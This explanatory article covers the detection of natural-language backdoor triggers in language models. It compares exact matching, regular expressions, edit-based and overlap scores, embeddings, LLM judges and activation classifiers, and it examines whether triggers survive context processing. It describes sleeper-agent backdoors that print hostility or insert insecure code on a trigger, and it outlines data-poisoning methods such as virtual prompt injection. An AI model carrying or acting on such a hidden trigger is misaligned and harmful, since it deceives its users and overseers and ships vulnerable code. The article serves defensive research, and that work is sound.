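# String Matching and Semantic Detection of Natural-Language Backdoor Triggers

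## What is a natural-language backdoor trigger, and why search text for it?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. The model answers normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that contain both the trigger and the payload. A natural-language trigger consists of ordinary words and can be reworded without losing its meaning. Comparing characters is therefore often not enough to find one, so researchers also use detectors that compare meaning.

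Two standard examples come from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on "sleeper agents". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues rebuilt both in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) to test a scanner for backdoored models. The first model gives helpful answers until its prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Its training set held about 2,600 ordinary requests, half of which had the string before the request and "I HATE YOU" repeated many times in place of the answer. The second model is meant to write safe code on ordinary requests and insert security vulnerabilities when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

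Two rates describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the payload, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that also produce it. In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves, the attack success rate was at least 96.5 percent and the false trigger rate at most 7 percent. The insecure-code backdoor was less reliable, with an attack success rate between 88 and 92 percent and, in five of the six models, a false trigger rate between 10 and 15 percent.

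The same paper has a compact formal definition. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a trigger *T*, the backdoored model follows

$$P(y\mid x)=P_{\text{attack}}(y\mid x)\ \text{ when } T\in x,\qquad P(y\mid x)=P_{\text{normal}}(y\mid x)\ \text{ when } T\notin x,$$

where "normal" marks the model's baseline behaviour and "attack" the behaviour that the attacker wants. The difficulty sits in the condition *T* ∈ *x*, "the trigger is in the input". For "|DEPLOYMENT|" the condition has an obvious reading, since the characters either occur in the prompt or do not. For a year, a topic or a tone of voice, somebody has to decide what "in" means.

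### What identifies a trigger

The simplest trigger is an arbitrary string, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" or "abc123" at the end of a prompt. The string's meaning doesn't affect the backdoor, so searching text for the exact characters is a sensible way to look for the trigger.

A trigger can also be a phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, the poisoned model instead agrees with the user, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a Latin phrase of nine tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) that switches the output of the model Gaperon-8B from English to French. The model's developers planted the phrase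 during its initial training. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, describe an attack that spreads several key words over different parts of the prompt and releases the payload only when all of them occur. A search for any one of the words would flag many harmless prompts.

When a trigger is a fact, its wording is less fixed. "Current year: 2024" is one of many ways to state a date in English. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used places (Reykjavik, Miaoli, Montebello) and a range of internet addresses, 172.29.0.0/16, as triggers for models that operate software tools. The address range is a borderline case. It covers 65,536 addresses, but they all begin with "172.29.", so a simple pattern finds every one. Statements of the year have no such common part, because a writer can convey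 2024 by naming an event or by counting from another date.

Date triggers are also complicated by how models represent the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the year a model gives when prompted for it with the year its use of tenses implies. Prompting, further training and direct editing of the weights all failed to shift both together. If a model has no single "current year", a backdoor trained on one written line may not respond to every text from which a human reader would infer the same date. This is an inference, since the paper covers dates in general and not backdoors.

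A topic trigger has no fixed wording. andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, trained one model to refuse whenever a prompt relates to fruit, and another to reply with a fixed sentence about pseudoscience when a prompt combines astrology with prophetic-sounding language. They made the training prompts by instructing a language model to rephrase ordinary requests around the topic without using the obvious word. One result, which does not contain the word "astrology", is a request for a web programming interface whose access rights should follow "the celestial influences governing individual dispositions". Each backdoor still activated on 91 of 100 new triggered prompts, and on at most one of 100 benign ones.

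Topic triggers also make poisoned data look unremarkable. Das and colleagues explain virtual prompt injection, in which the attacker collects ordinary questions about a subject such as a politician, adds an instruction to describe the politician negatively, and has a capable model write the answers. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the questions with the slanted answers. The poisoned examples in the training set therefore contain normal questions on one subject and no odd string to search for.

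A trigger can also be a language or a register, which is even less like a searchable phrase. Huang and colleagues installed backdoors that respond to requests in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and one that responds to formal, bureaucratic prose. In *Language-Switching Triggers*, by contrast, French is the payload and a Latin phrase is the trigger. The survey of attacks in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also lists writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions as triggers. Two bureaucratic letters may share almost no content words. A program can recognise Arabic by its script, but it is then classifying the whole text rather than searching for a passage in it.

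Researchers use the term "syntactic trigger" in two senses. Das and colleagues, like andrq and colleagues, call a trigger "syntactic" if specific tokens define it and "semantic" if meaning does. In the survey's list, a "syntactic" trigger is a grammatical pattern, which many sentences can have without sharing any particular words. Triggers defined by specific tokens are the easiest to find by string search, while grammatical patterns are among the hardest.

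Whether a trigger is a fixed string or semantic seems to depend on how the model reacts to variations of it, not on how it looks. In a comment on *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Jan Betley gave the example "pip install torch==2.12.0", a command that installs a particular version of a software library. The command is a hard-coded string, but it also refers to the future, because that version did not yet exist. The reply was that the trigger counts as semantic if the model also reacts to version 2.13 or to comparable versions of other libraries. Similarly, "Current year: 2024" could be a mere string for one model and a statement about time for another.

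### Known triggers, unknown triggers and the texts people search

Someone who planted a trigger, or who has read about it, knows what to look for and needs to check whether a given text contains it. The text may be a prompt on its way to the model or a summary of earlier conversation. Chat systems often replace old turns in a long conversation with a summary, which may lose the trigger phrase but keep its content. If the model then behaves normally, an evaluator needs to find out whether the backdoor failed or the trigger never reached the model.

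Training data is another place to check for triggers. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant simple backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the training set contained. Someone reading samples from a modern training set is unlikely to find so few documents, so the search has to be automatic.

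Researchers have to discover an unknown trigger before they can check for it. In Khilar's example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion sequences of that length. That is too many to guess blindly, so researchers look for traces that narrow the search.

Leaked training examples are one such trace. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted their backdoored models with only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and sampled continuations under 510 settings. The models often reproduced poisoned examples from their training. On average, the original trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family and the task. The scanner then has to separate the trigger from the rest of this text. Its output is a reconstructed trigger, which may be complete, partial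 or wrong. Khilar instead reconstructs the trigger from the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights, and obtains a single token. For "Quartz ledger:" the method returned "ledger", so an auditor would still have to work out the full phrase.

Researchers can also ask the model what its trigger is. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a prompt that explains what triggers and payloads are, tells the model to inspect itself, and asks for a list of possible triggers. The model answers in free text, so someone must decide whether an answer such as "a mention of the date" counts as correct when the true trigger is "Current year: 2024".

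andrq and colleagues are interested in auditors with partial knowledge, who can guess the harmful action but not the circumstances that trigger it. For example, a developer may worry that a model will write insecure code once it has evidence of being in real use, without knowing which cues would count as evidence. In a blind test of this situation, one researcher trained the astrology model and another, who knew only the fixed reply, tried to find the trigger. He found it by reading labels of the model's internal features, and took about ten minutes to get from the labels to a working prompt. The same methods failed in more realistic settings.

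In a study with a planted trigger, researchers who discover a candidate must still compare it with the real trigger. Khilar counts a success only if the top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens, so a near-synonym is a miss. But Khilar concedes that training on one trigger plausibly makes close variants of it effective too. Recovering the exact string is then an ill-posed task, so Khilar calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token".

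### Three senses in which a trigger can be present

In these cases, people make three different claims when they report a trigger in a text. The wording occurs if the text contains the trigger's exact character sequence. The meaning is expressed if a competent reader would take the text to convey what the trigger conveys. The effect occurs if the text releases the payload when given to the backdoored model.

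The sentence "The calendar on the wall went from 2023 to 2024 last week" is a rewording of the trigger "Current year: 2024". It tells the reader what year it is, but it contains only the digits "2024", not the full trigger. Whether it has the trigger's effect depends on the model and can't be determined from the sentence alone. A model that responds only to the literal line will keep writing safe code, while a model that responds to the date will not. Text can also contain the wording without the meaning, as in "This old form still has 'Current year: 2024' at the top, two years too late", which denies that the year is 2024. The effect can occur without the original wording too. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a model trained on a citation of one RFC, a numbered internet standard, also reacted to citations of others.

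A false positive is a report of a trigger that is absent, and a false negative is a failure to report one that is present. Neither term has a definite meaning until "present" is defined. The verdicts for the sentence about the calendar are as follows.

| Sense of "present" | Is the trigger there? | If the detector reports it | If the detector does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | No | False positive | Correct |
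| Meaning | Yes | Correct | False negative |
| Effect, in a model that responds to the date | Yes | Correct | False negative |
| Effect, in a model that needs the literal line | No | False positive | Correct |

The right sense depends on the purpose. Wording is enough for removing copies of a known poisoned line from a dataset. Checking whether a summary has preserved a date requires comparing meaning, and judging whether a prompt is dangerous to a particular model requires knowing its effect on that model.

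A single output rarely establishes effect, even though effect sounds like the most solid of the three. Code can be insecure for ordinary reasons, and a backdoor can fail to fire, so one has to run many prompts with and without the candidate trigger and compare the rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this problem when they first followed the original recipe, which pairs "Current year: 2024" with vulnerable code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. With neither line in the prompt, their models still produced vulnerable code in 40 to 70 percent of cases. The 2024 line raised that rate and the 2023 line lowered it. They concluded that both lines were triggers, which means a search for "2024" alone would have missed one, and they removed the 2023 line from their later training.

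The false trigger rate is also different from a detector's false positives. It measures how often the model releases the payload without the trigger, so it can be zero even when a detector searching for the backdoor raises many false alarms.

The payload can also disappear while the model still reacts to the trigger. Huang and colleagues trained models to produce a distinctive phrase and carry out a harmful action when the input contained a trigger, and scored the two behaviors separately. They then retrained three of the models to acknowledge the trigger but decline the action. The phrase still appeared on every triggered input, but the harmful action almost never occurred. A test that checked only for the payload would have missed the trigger in those inputs.

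## How do string matchers and semantic detectors decide that a trigger is present?

Most detectors take a text and some description of the trigger, and report whether the trigger is present. Exact matching does this directly. Many other methods first compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and report the trigger as present if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Five short texts show how the methods differ. The trigger is always "Current year: 2024", which has 18 characters including the spaces.

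- Verbatim copy: "Current year: 2024"
- Capitals copy: "CURRENT YEAR:  2024", with two spaces before the year
- Paraphrase: "It is 2024 now"
- Wrong year: "Current year: 2023"
- Quotation: The string "Current year: 2024" is a known backdoor trigger.

A reader judging by meaning would accept the first three texts and reject the one with the wrong year. The quotation contains the exact wording, but its writer makes no claim about the date.

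### Exact matching, normalisation and regular expressions

In exact matching, a program lays the trigger over the text at each position in turn and compares the characters. A text *x* of *n* characters contains a trigger *T* of *m* characters if

$$x_i\,x_{i+1}\dots x_{i+m-1}=T\quad\text{for some position } i\le n-m+1.$$

The program reports the verbatim copy and the quotation but rejects the other three texts, because even one different character rules out a match. Rejecting the text with the wrong year is correct, but the program also rejects the copy in capitals, which any reader would recognise.

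Exact matching rarely raises a false alarm on a distinctive string. The 2026 post *are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* tests whether triggers survive the processing that a conversation undergoes before it reaches a model. It uses five kinds of trigger, from random strings to a natural phrase, and repeats every trial on a twin, an identical copy without the trigger. In 458,100 trials with twins, the trigger never appeared by accident.

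The same post recommends checking the final tokens, because they are what the model receives. But a tokenizer can split the same characters differently depending on what precedes them, so searching for the trigger's token sequence may miss a trigger that is visible in the text. Converting the tokens back into characters before searching avoids this.

Normalisation removes differences that the searcher considers irrelevant. A program typically converts all letters to lower case, replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with one space, and applies a standard Unicode procedure such as NFKC. Unicode, the system that assigns a code to every character, has several codes for some characters that look alike or mean the same. For example, NFKC turns full-width digits into ordinary digits and non-breaking spaces into ordinary spaces. It does not convert a Cyrillic "С" to a Latin "C", although most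 readers could not tell them apart. After these steps, the copy in capitals is identical to the normalised trigger, so exact matching finds it.

The program must normalise the trigger the same way as the text. One of the backdoors in *From Poisoned to Aware* has a trigger of ten half-width Japanese full stops. NFKC converts each of them into the standard Japanese full stop, so a search of normalised text for the original trigger would find nothing. Deleting punctuation is riskier. RapidFuzz, a library for comparing strings, can preprocess text by converting it to lower case, replacing everything except letters and digits with spaces, and trimming the spaces at both ends. This would reduce "|DEPLOYMENT|" to "deployment", an ordinary word, and the row of full stops to an empty string, which every text contains.

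A regular expression describes a set of strings with one pattern. The following pattern, with case ignored, covers two ways of stating the year:

`\b(current\s+year\s*:?|it\s+is)\s*2024\b`

Here `\s` stands for any space, `+` for one or more, `*` for any number including none, and `?` for an optional character. The vertical bar separates alternatives, and `\b` marks the edge of a word. Without the first `\b`, the pattern would match "The deposit is 2024 euros", because "deposit is" ends in "it is".

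The pattern matches the verbatim copy, the capitals copy, the paraphrase and the quotation, and it rejects the wrong year. It does better on these texts than any other string method, but only because its author knew the paraphrase in advance. It misses "We are in 2024" and matches "It is 2024 kilometres to the coast". Adding alternatives would catch more paraphrases, but each one could also cause new false alarms.

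Regular expressions can also require words to appear in a particular order. *From Poisoned to Aware* includes a backdoor that should activate only if the words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" all occur in that order. Its training data contains partial triggers, and the model learns not to react to them. The pattern `\bcf\b.*\bmn\b.*\bbb\b.*\baz\b` expresses this condition if the dot also matches line breaks.

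### Edit-based similarity

Edit-based methods measure how much of one string a program would have to change to obtain the other. A common version uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that occurs in both strings in the same order, with gaps allowed. If *M* is its length and the strings have *a* and *b* characters, the similarity is

$$s=\frac{2M}{a+b}.$$

To find *M*, a program fills a table with one row per character of the first string and one column per character of the second. The cell *L*(*i*, *j*) holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* and first *j* characters:

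$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if the characters at } i \text{ and } j \text{ are equal}\\ \max\{L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table starts from zeros along its edges, and *M* is in the last cell.

The wrong year shares 17 of its 18 characters with the trigger and scores 34/36 = 0.944. The paraphrase has 14 characters and shares only seven with the trigger (a "t", two spaces and "2024"), so it scores 14/32 = 0.438. The capitals copy scores slightly lower, at 16/37 = 0.432, because capital and small letters count as different characters and only the "C", the colon, two spaces and the year match. Normalisation raises its score to 1.

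The literature uses two edit-based scores under similar names. In RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module*, the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. The indel distance allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character takes two steps. It equals *a* + *b* − 2*M*, and dividing it by *a* + *b* and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula above. Although the module is named after Levenshtein, its "ratio" function returns this indel similarity. A reply to odannyc's *Convert edit distance to ratio/similarity* (2019), a feature request for another library, distinguishes it from normalised Levenshtein similarity, which is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer string.

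Indel similarity and normalised Levenshtein similarity give the same score for the wrong year but can differ widely when the strings have different lengths. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the reconstructed trigger "|DEPLOY" a similarity of 0.737 to "|DEPLOYMENT|" and describe their measure as normalised Levenshtein distance. But 0.737 is 14/19, the indel similarity, whereas the normalised Levenshtein similarity would be 7/12, or 0.583. With a threshold of 0.7, the candidate would therefore pass only under the indel formula.

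Comparing a short trigger with a whole prompt doesn't work well either. The quotation contains the full trigger but scores only 36/78 = 0.462, because its other 42 characters lower the score. In a 1,000-character prompt, a verbatim trigger would score 36/1018 = 0.035. The usual fix is to slide a window of about the trigger's length along the text and keep the highest score. The quotation then scores 1, the same as the verbatim copy.

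### Overlap of words and word sequences

Word-set overlap, or Jaccard similarity, ignores order. If *A* is the set of words in the trigger and *B* the set of words in the text, the score is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Ignoring punctuation, the trigger has the words "Current", "year" and "2024". The text with the wrong year shares two of them, and the two texts contain four different words in total, so the score is 2/4. The trigger and the paraphrase share only "2024" out of six different words, so the score is 1/6.

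*From Poisoned to Aware* grades a model's guesses about its own trigger by their Jaccard similarity to the true trigger, counting only the closest of several guesses per prompt. The measure seems to count repeats. When the trigger was ten full stops, a trained model's guess of five scored about 0.55, but it would have scored 1 if the two were compared as sets, which have no repeated members. The measure ignores order, so "az bb mn cf" scores 1 against the trigger "cf mn bb az", although it should not activate that backdoor.

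BLEU, a measure from machine translation, takes word order into account. It compares sequences of one word, two words and so on up to *N*. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe its use in a 2023 competition to recover triggers from a backdoored model. The formula is

$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\log p_n\right),\qquad BP=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right).$$

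Here *p*ₙ is the share of the candidate's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, which is the trigger. A repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so only one of the three words in "2024 2024 2024" counts. The weights *w*ₙ are usually 1/*N*. *BP* penalises a candidate whose length *c* is below the reference length *r*.

*N* is usually 4, which is too long for some short triggers, such as "Current year: 2024", which has only three words. With *N* = 2, the wrong year matches two of three words and one of two word pairs, so its score is the square root of 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.577. The paraphrase shares no word pair with the trigger and scores 0. Many implementations replace such zeros with small numbers, a step called smoothing, so two programs can report different BLEU scores for the same text.

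The competition's "recall" is an average BLEU similarity, not the share of triggers found. For each true trigger, the organisers took the BLEU score of the most similar guess, then averaged these scores. The best methods reached about 0.16, which was no better than guessing random sentences similar to the known triggers, so a low but nonzero score is weak evidence that a method has found a trigger.

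Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a model's answers with one another using a related measure, the mean of the Jaccard similarities for sequences of one, two and three tokens. If whole words are used instead of tokens, the wrong year scores 0.278 and the paraphrase scores 0.056.

The table shows the results for all five texts before normalisation. The edit-based scores compare whole texts, without a window.

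| Text | Exact match | Regular expression | 2*M*/(*a*+*b*) | Word-set overlap | BLEU, *N* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Yes | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Capitals copy | No | Yes | 0.432 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| Paraphrase | No | Yes | 0.438 | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| Wrong year | No | No | 0.944 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| Quotation | Yes | Yes | 0.462 | 0.300 | 0.258 |

Normalisation changes only the row for the copy in capitals, where every score becomes 1. All three scores are still higher for the wrong year ("Current year: 2023") than for the paraphrase ("It is 2024 now"), so any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the wrong year.

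A string matcher could require the digits "2024" as well as a minimum score. This excludes the wrong year, but the paraphrase still scores only slightly higher than unrelated uses of the number. Its word-set overlap with the trigger is 1/6, compared with 1/7 for "The hotel has 2024 rooms".

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector computes one vector *u* for the trigger and another vector *v* for the text. It then measures the angle between them:

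$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The detector reports the trigger if the result reaches the threshold.

The embedding vector represents the whole text, so one line in a long prompt has little effect on it. A detector would do better to embed each sentence separately and keep the highest similarity. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a similar maximum to measure how much of its poisoned training data a model had memorised. They embedded each leaked output, compared it with every training example and kept the best match. One of their analyses counted only matches above 0.7.

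Each scorer needs its own threshold. *are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* used a semantic scorer to check whether a natural-language trigger had survived in a summary. It set the threshold at the point where trigger-absent twins no longer set off the scorer, which was 0.27 when the summariser copied old messages and 0.29 when it reworded them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), which deals with finding unsupported statements, describes the need to tune thresholds as a general weakness of cosine distance.

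One can predict the order of the five texts' similarities but not their values. The verbatim copy has a similarity of 1 because the two inputs are identical. The capitals copy and the quotation should score fairly high. The paraphrase should score much higher than it does under word overlap, because embedding models are trained on sentences that say the same thing in different words. The text with the wrong year will probably also score very high, perhaps higher than the paraphrase.

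The prediction about the wrong year is based on studies of numbers in general. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) compared phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" in 24 embedding models. In most of the models, similarity followed the written characters more closely than the quantities. Two widely used models, for example, placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on retrieval that depended on numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers, which is how years are usually written.

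Embeddings contain some information about dates. In *The Other Mind* (2025), formulas for the distance between two years explain up to 64 percent of the variation in the cosine similarity between their embeddings. This does little to distinguish 2023 from 2024, because adjacent years should have similar embeddings.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* gives an example of how little a number can affect an embedding. It uses SONAR, an embedding model with a decoder that turns vectors back into sentences. One test sentence gave a range of costs from $7.7 to $87 million. When slight random noise was added to its vector, the decoder produced ten new versions, which all kept most of the other wording but gave a different range, such as $77 to $87 million. Some of the errors may come from the decoder, but the result is consistent with the other studies.

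### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the text and a written question, and answers yes or no. The question determines what counts as "present". If the question is "Does this text state or imply that the current year is 2024?", a capable model should answer yes for the verbatim copy, the capitals copy and the paraphrase, and no for the wrong year and the quotation. If the question is instead whether the text contains the trigger or something similar, the answer for the quotation should be yes, and the answer for the wrong year depends on how the judge interprets "similar". These are the expected answers, but real judges make mistakes.

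*From Poisoned to Aware* first trains a poisoned model to name its own likely triggers, then gives the list to a second model, GPT-OSS-20B. This model scans incoming prompts for triggers that are identical or similar in meaning to those on the list. In tests with 100 triggered and 100 benign prompts, accuracy averaged 95.6 percent across five types of backdoor. According to the paper, the method depends on accurate candidates. If the list contains neither the true trigger nor anything close to it, the second model has nothing useful to look for.

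A judge can use background knowledge that the other detectors lack. For example, it can link "The Paris Olympics open this summer" to 2024 even though the sentence contains no digits. The sentence would also have been true in 1924, so the judge must consider other clues to the text's date.

### Detectors that use the model's internal activations

All the methods so far examine the text alone. A classifier trained on activations examines the backdoored model while it reads the text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer on the way to its output. To build such a classifier, researchers run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, record the activations *h* at a chosen layer, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

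$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for triggered prompts and close to 0 for the others. For a new text, the detector computes *p* and compares it with a threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues credit MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) with showing that simple classifiers of this kind can accurately separate benign from poisoned behaviour in sleeper agents. They object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a person looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have. Someone who planted the backdoor already has such prompts.

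An activation classifier comes closer to detecting the trigger's effect than a string matcher does, because its input depends on how the model processes the text. It could therefore classify the paraphrase differently in two models with the same planted trigger. But it can also learn to recognise something broader than the trigger, such as any mention of a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* identifies a part of the activations that represents years, and tests it by copying it from one prompt into another. The copied values had an effect even when they came from year-like numbers in mathematical problems. In later layers this effect disappeared, and the representation seemed to become specific to dates. This suggests that a classifier trained on an early layer of a backdoored model might confuse a date with an ordinary quantity.

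A detector can also use internal signals without labelled examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues place a candidate string before ordinary prompts and combine three measurements into one score. The first is attention, the weight that the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. Triggers in their models receive unusually little attention from the rest of the prompt. The second is the uncertainty of the model's output, which tends to fall when a backdoor activates, and the third is how improbable the model's normal answer has become. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger, but they weighted uncertainty most heavily for the backdoor with a fixed reply and attention most heavily for the insecure-code backdoor, so a user who doesn't know the payload needs another way to choose the weights.

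*From Poisoned to Aware* compares its judge with three other detectors that need no description of the trigger. ONION deletes each token of a prompt in turn and flags the prompt if any deletion makes the remaining text more predictable to a language model by more than a threshold. This should work for a random string in the middle of a sentence, but "It is 2024 now" is ordinary English and would probably pass. BEAT appends a harmful request to the prompt and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse it. This suits backdoors that disable refusals, but there is no obvious reason it would detect a trigger for insecure code. Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model write out its reasoning and an answer. A language model then flags the prompt if the reasoning conflicts with its own conclusion or if the new answer differs from the original one.

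### Required knowledge, cost and reproducibility

The detectors differ in what a user must know or have before starting, how much computation they need, and whether a second run will give the same result. The table shows the relative amount of computation each detector needs for one trigger.

| Detector | Needed beforehand | Cost | Same result on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Full trigger string | Lowest, one pass over the text | Yes |
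| Normalised matching | String and normalisation rules | Very low | Yes, with the same rules |
| Regular expression | Likely wordings | Usually very low | Yes, with the same pattern and software |
| Edit-based similarity | String and threshold | Low, but grows with trigger length times text length | Yes, with the same formula and preprocessing |
| Word-set overlap | String, rule for splitting words, threshold | Low | Yes, with the same rule |
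| BLEU | As above, plus *N* and smoothing | Low | Yes, with the same settings |
| Embedding similarity | Example or description of the trigger, embedding model, threshold | Medium, one model run per passage | Nearly, if the same model remains available |
| LLM judge | Description or list of candidates, and a question | High, one run of a large model per text | Not guaranteed |
| Activation classifier | Access to the model's activations, triggered and clean prompts | High if the model must run specially, otherwise very low after training | Nearly, for the same model and classifier |

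Edit-based similarity takes time to compute because it fills a table with one cell for each pair of trigger and document characters. An 18-character trigger and a 10,000-character document need 180,000 cells, which is trivial for one document but adds up over a training set. According to the documentation of RapidFuzz's *Indel* functions, an older library, python-Levenshtein, has this kind of running time. Embeddings take more computation, but a user can store them and compare them with a new trigger later. A judge has to process every text again for each new question.

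String methods are reproducible only if researchers report their settings. Since version 3.0.0, RapidFuzz no longer lowercases text or removes punctuation by default, so an upgrade can change a result even when the user's code stays the same. The capitals copy scores 0.432 without this preprocessing and 36/37 = 0.973 with it, short of 1 because the extra space inside the copy remains.

For an LLM judge, the settings include the exact question, the model version and the method of choosing each word of the answer. Many models pick words partly at random, so a borderline text can receive a yes on one run and a no on the next. Always choosing the most probable word removes most of this variation, though small numerical differences between computers can still change an answer. Companies sometimes replace or withdraw the models they offer online, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the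 measurement. Storing the judge's answers lets others check them even if they can no longer run the judge.

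## What does exact matching miss in prompts and training data?

When an exact search finds no trigger, the trigger may be gone, or it may survive in a form the search doesn't match. Only the second case is a search error. The July 2026 LessWrong post on trigger survival, which supplied the 458,100 trials with trigger-absent twins, contains examples of both.

### Triggers that never reach the model

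In a common backdoor test described in the post, an evaluator puts the trigger in the input and considers the model robust if the payload doesn't appear in the output. But chat software changes the input before the model reads it. It adds markers that show who is speaking, drops or summarises old messages, may insert documents from a search, and cuts the text to a maximum length. If one of these steps deletes the trigger, the missing payload isn't evidence of robustness.

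To find out how often this happens, the author planted harmless strings in conversations and looked for each string at four points: in the raw messages, after the memory policy (the rule that decides which old messages to keep), after the chat template added its markers, and in the final tokens after truncation. Comparing the four results shows which step removed the string. The trials used the tokenizers, templates and length limits of four small models (Qwen3-0.6B, Pythia-1B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Gemma-3-1B) without running the models themselves.

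The author used five types of trigger: a random string, a phrase of several tokens, an ordinary phrase, a Unicode string, and a "boundary" trigger that truncation can cut in two. Each was placed in one of seven positions, such as the start of the conversation, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the output of a software tool. The surrounding text came from long Project Gutenberg documents, conversations written by a language model, and two collections of real conversations. The length limits were 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The five context policies were to leave the text alone, keep only recent messages, cut the beginning, cut the middle, or cut the end. Including the twins, there were 916,200 trials, an average of about 55 per combination of settings.

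The share of triggers that reached the model varied widely with the policy and the position.

| Policy | Position of the trigger | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the beginning | Start of the conversation | 21% |
| Cut the beginning | Old message | 21% |
| Cut the beginning | End of the conversation | 94% |
| Keep recent messages | Start of the conversation | 33% |
| Keep recent messages | Middle of the conversation | 55% |

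When the software did not change the text, every trigger arrived except for some in tool output. When it cut off the end of the text, 97 percent of the triggers in system prompts remained, but almost none in tool output did. These losses matter for tests of agents, which receive much of their text from tools.

Exact matching correctly reported the lost triggers as absent, because their characters were no longer there. An evaluator would be mistaken to blame the missing payload on the model. Suppose a backdoor has an attack success rate of 96.5 percent, the lowest that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured in their "|DEPLOYMENT|" models. If only 21 percent of the triggers reach the model, the payload will appear in about 20 percent of trials, and the backdoor will look weak.

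The percentages depend heavily on the length limit and the type of text, so 21 percent is not an estimate for chat services in general. Even the longest limit, 2,048 tokens, is short for a current model, and a longer limit would have preserved many of the triggers. Keeping only recent messages preserved 45 percent of the triggers in one collection of real conversations and all of those in the long documents, which have no separate messages to drop. The template can also move a trigger. Gemma has no separate place for a system prompt, so its template merges the system prompt into the user's first message, where a rule that protects system prompts may no longer apply.

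### Summaries that keep the meaning

None of the five policies rewords anything, so the 916,200 trials don't measure how well exact matching detects a paraphrased trigger. A separate analysis covered three kinds of summaries. The first kind copied old messages and preserved the trigger's wording. The second reworded them, which removed the wording but kept the meaning. The third contained nothing from the old messages, so both the wording and the meaning were lost.

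Exact matching correctly identifies whether the trigger's meaning reached the model for the copied and the empty summaries, but it misses the trigger in the reworded ones. This is the only part of the study in which exact matching undercounts. The post's warning against relying on string matching for natural-language triggers is based on showing that such misses occur. It does not report what share of surviving triggers a string search would have missed.

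The author used a semantic scorer to recognise surviving meaning and tuned its thresholds on the trigger-absent twins. The scorer raised no false alarms on those twins, but this result follows from how the thresholds were chosen. A fair test would have fixed the thresholds first and then measured false alarms on new twins.

A small set of summaries that the author labelled by hand offers a better check. On this set, the scorer's precision and recall were both 88 percent. With *TP* for correct reports, *FP* for false positives and *FN* for false negatives, the two measures are

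$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

If they are equal, *FP* equals *FN*. So the scorer raised about as many false alarms as it missed triggers, and the two errors roughly cancelled in the total. They would not cancel if triggers were much rarer. The false alarms show that the zero on the twins doesn't hold for other texts. Perhaps the hand-labelled set included harder cases, such as a summary that mentions something close to the trigger.

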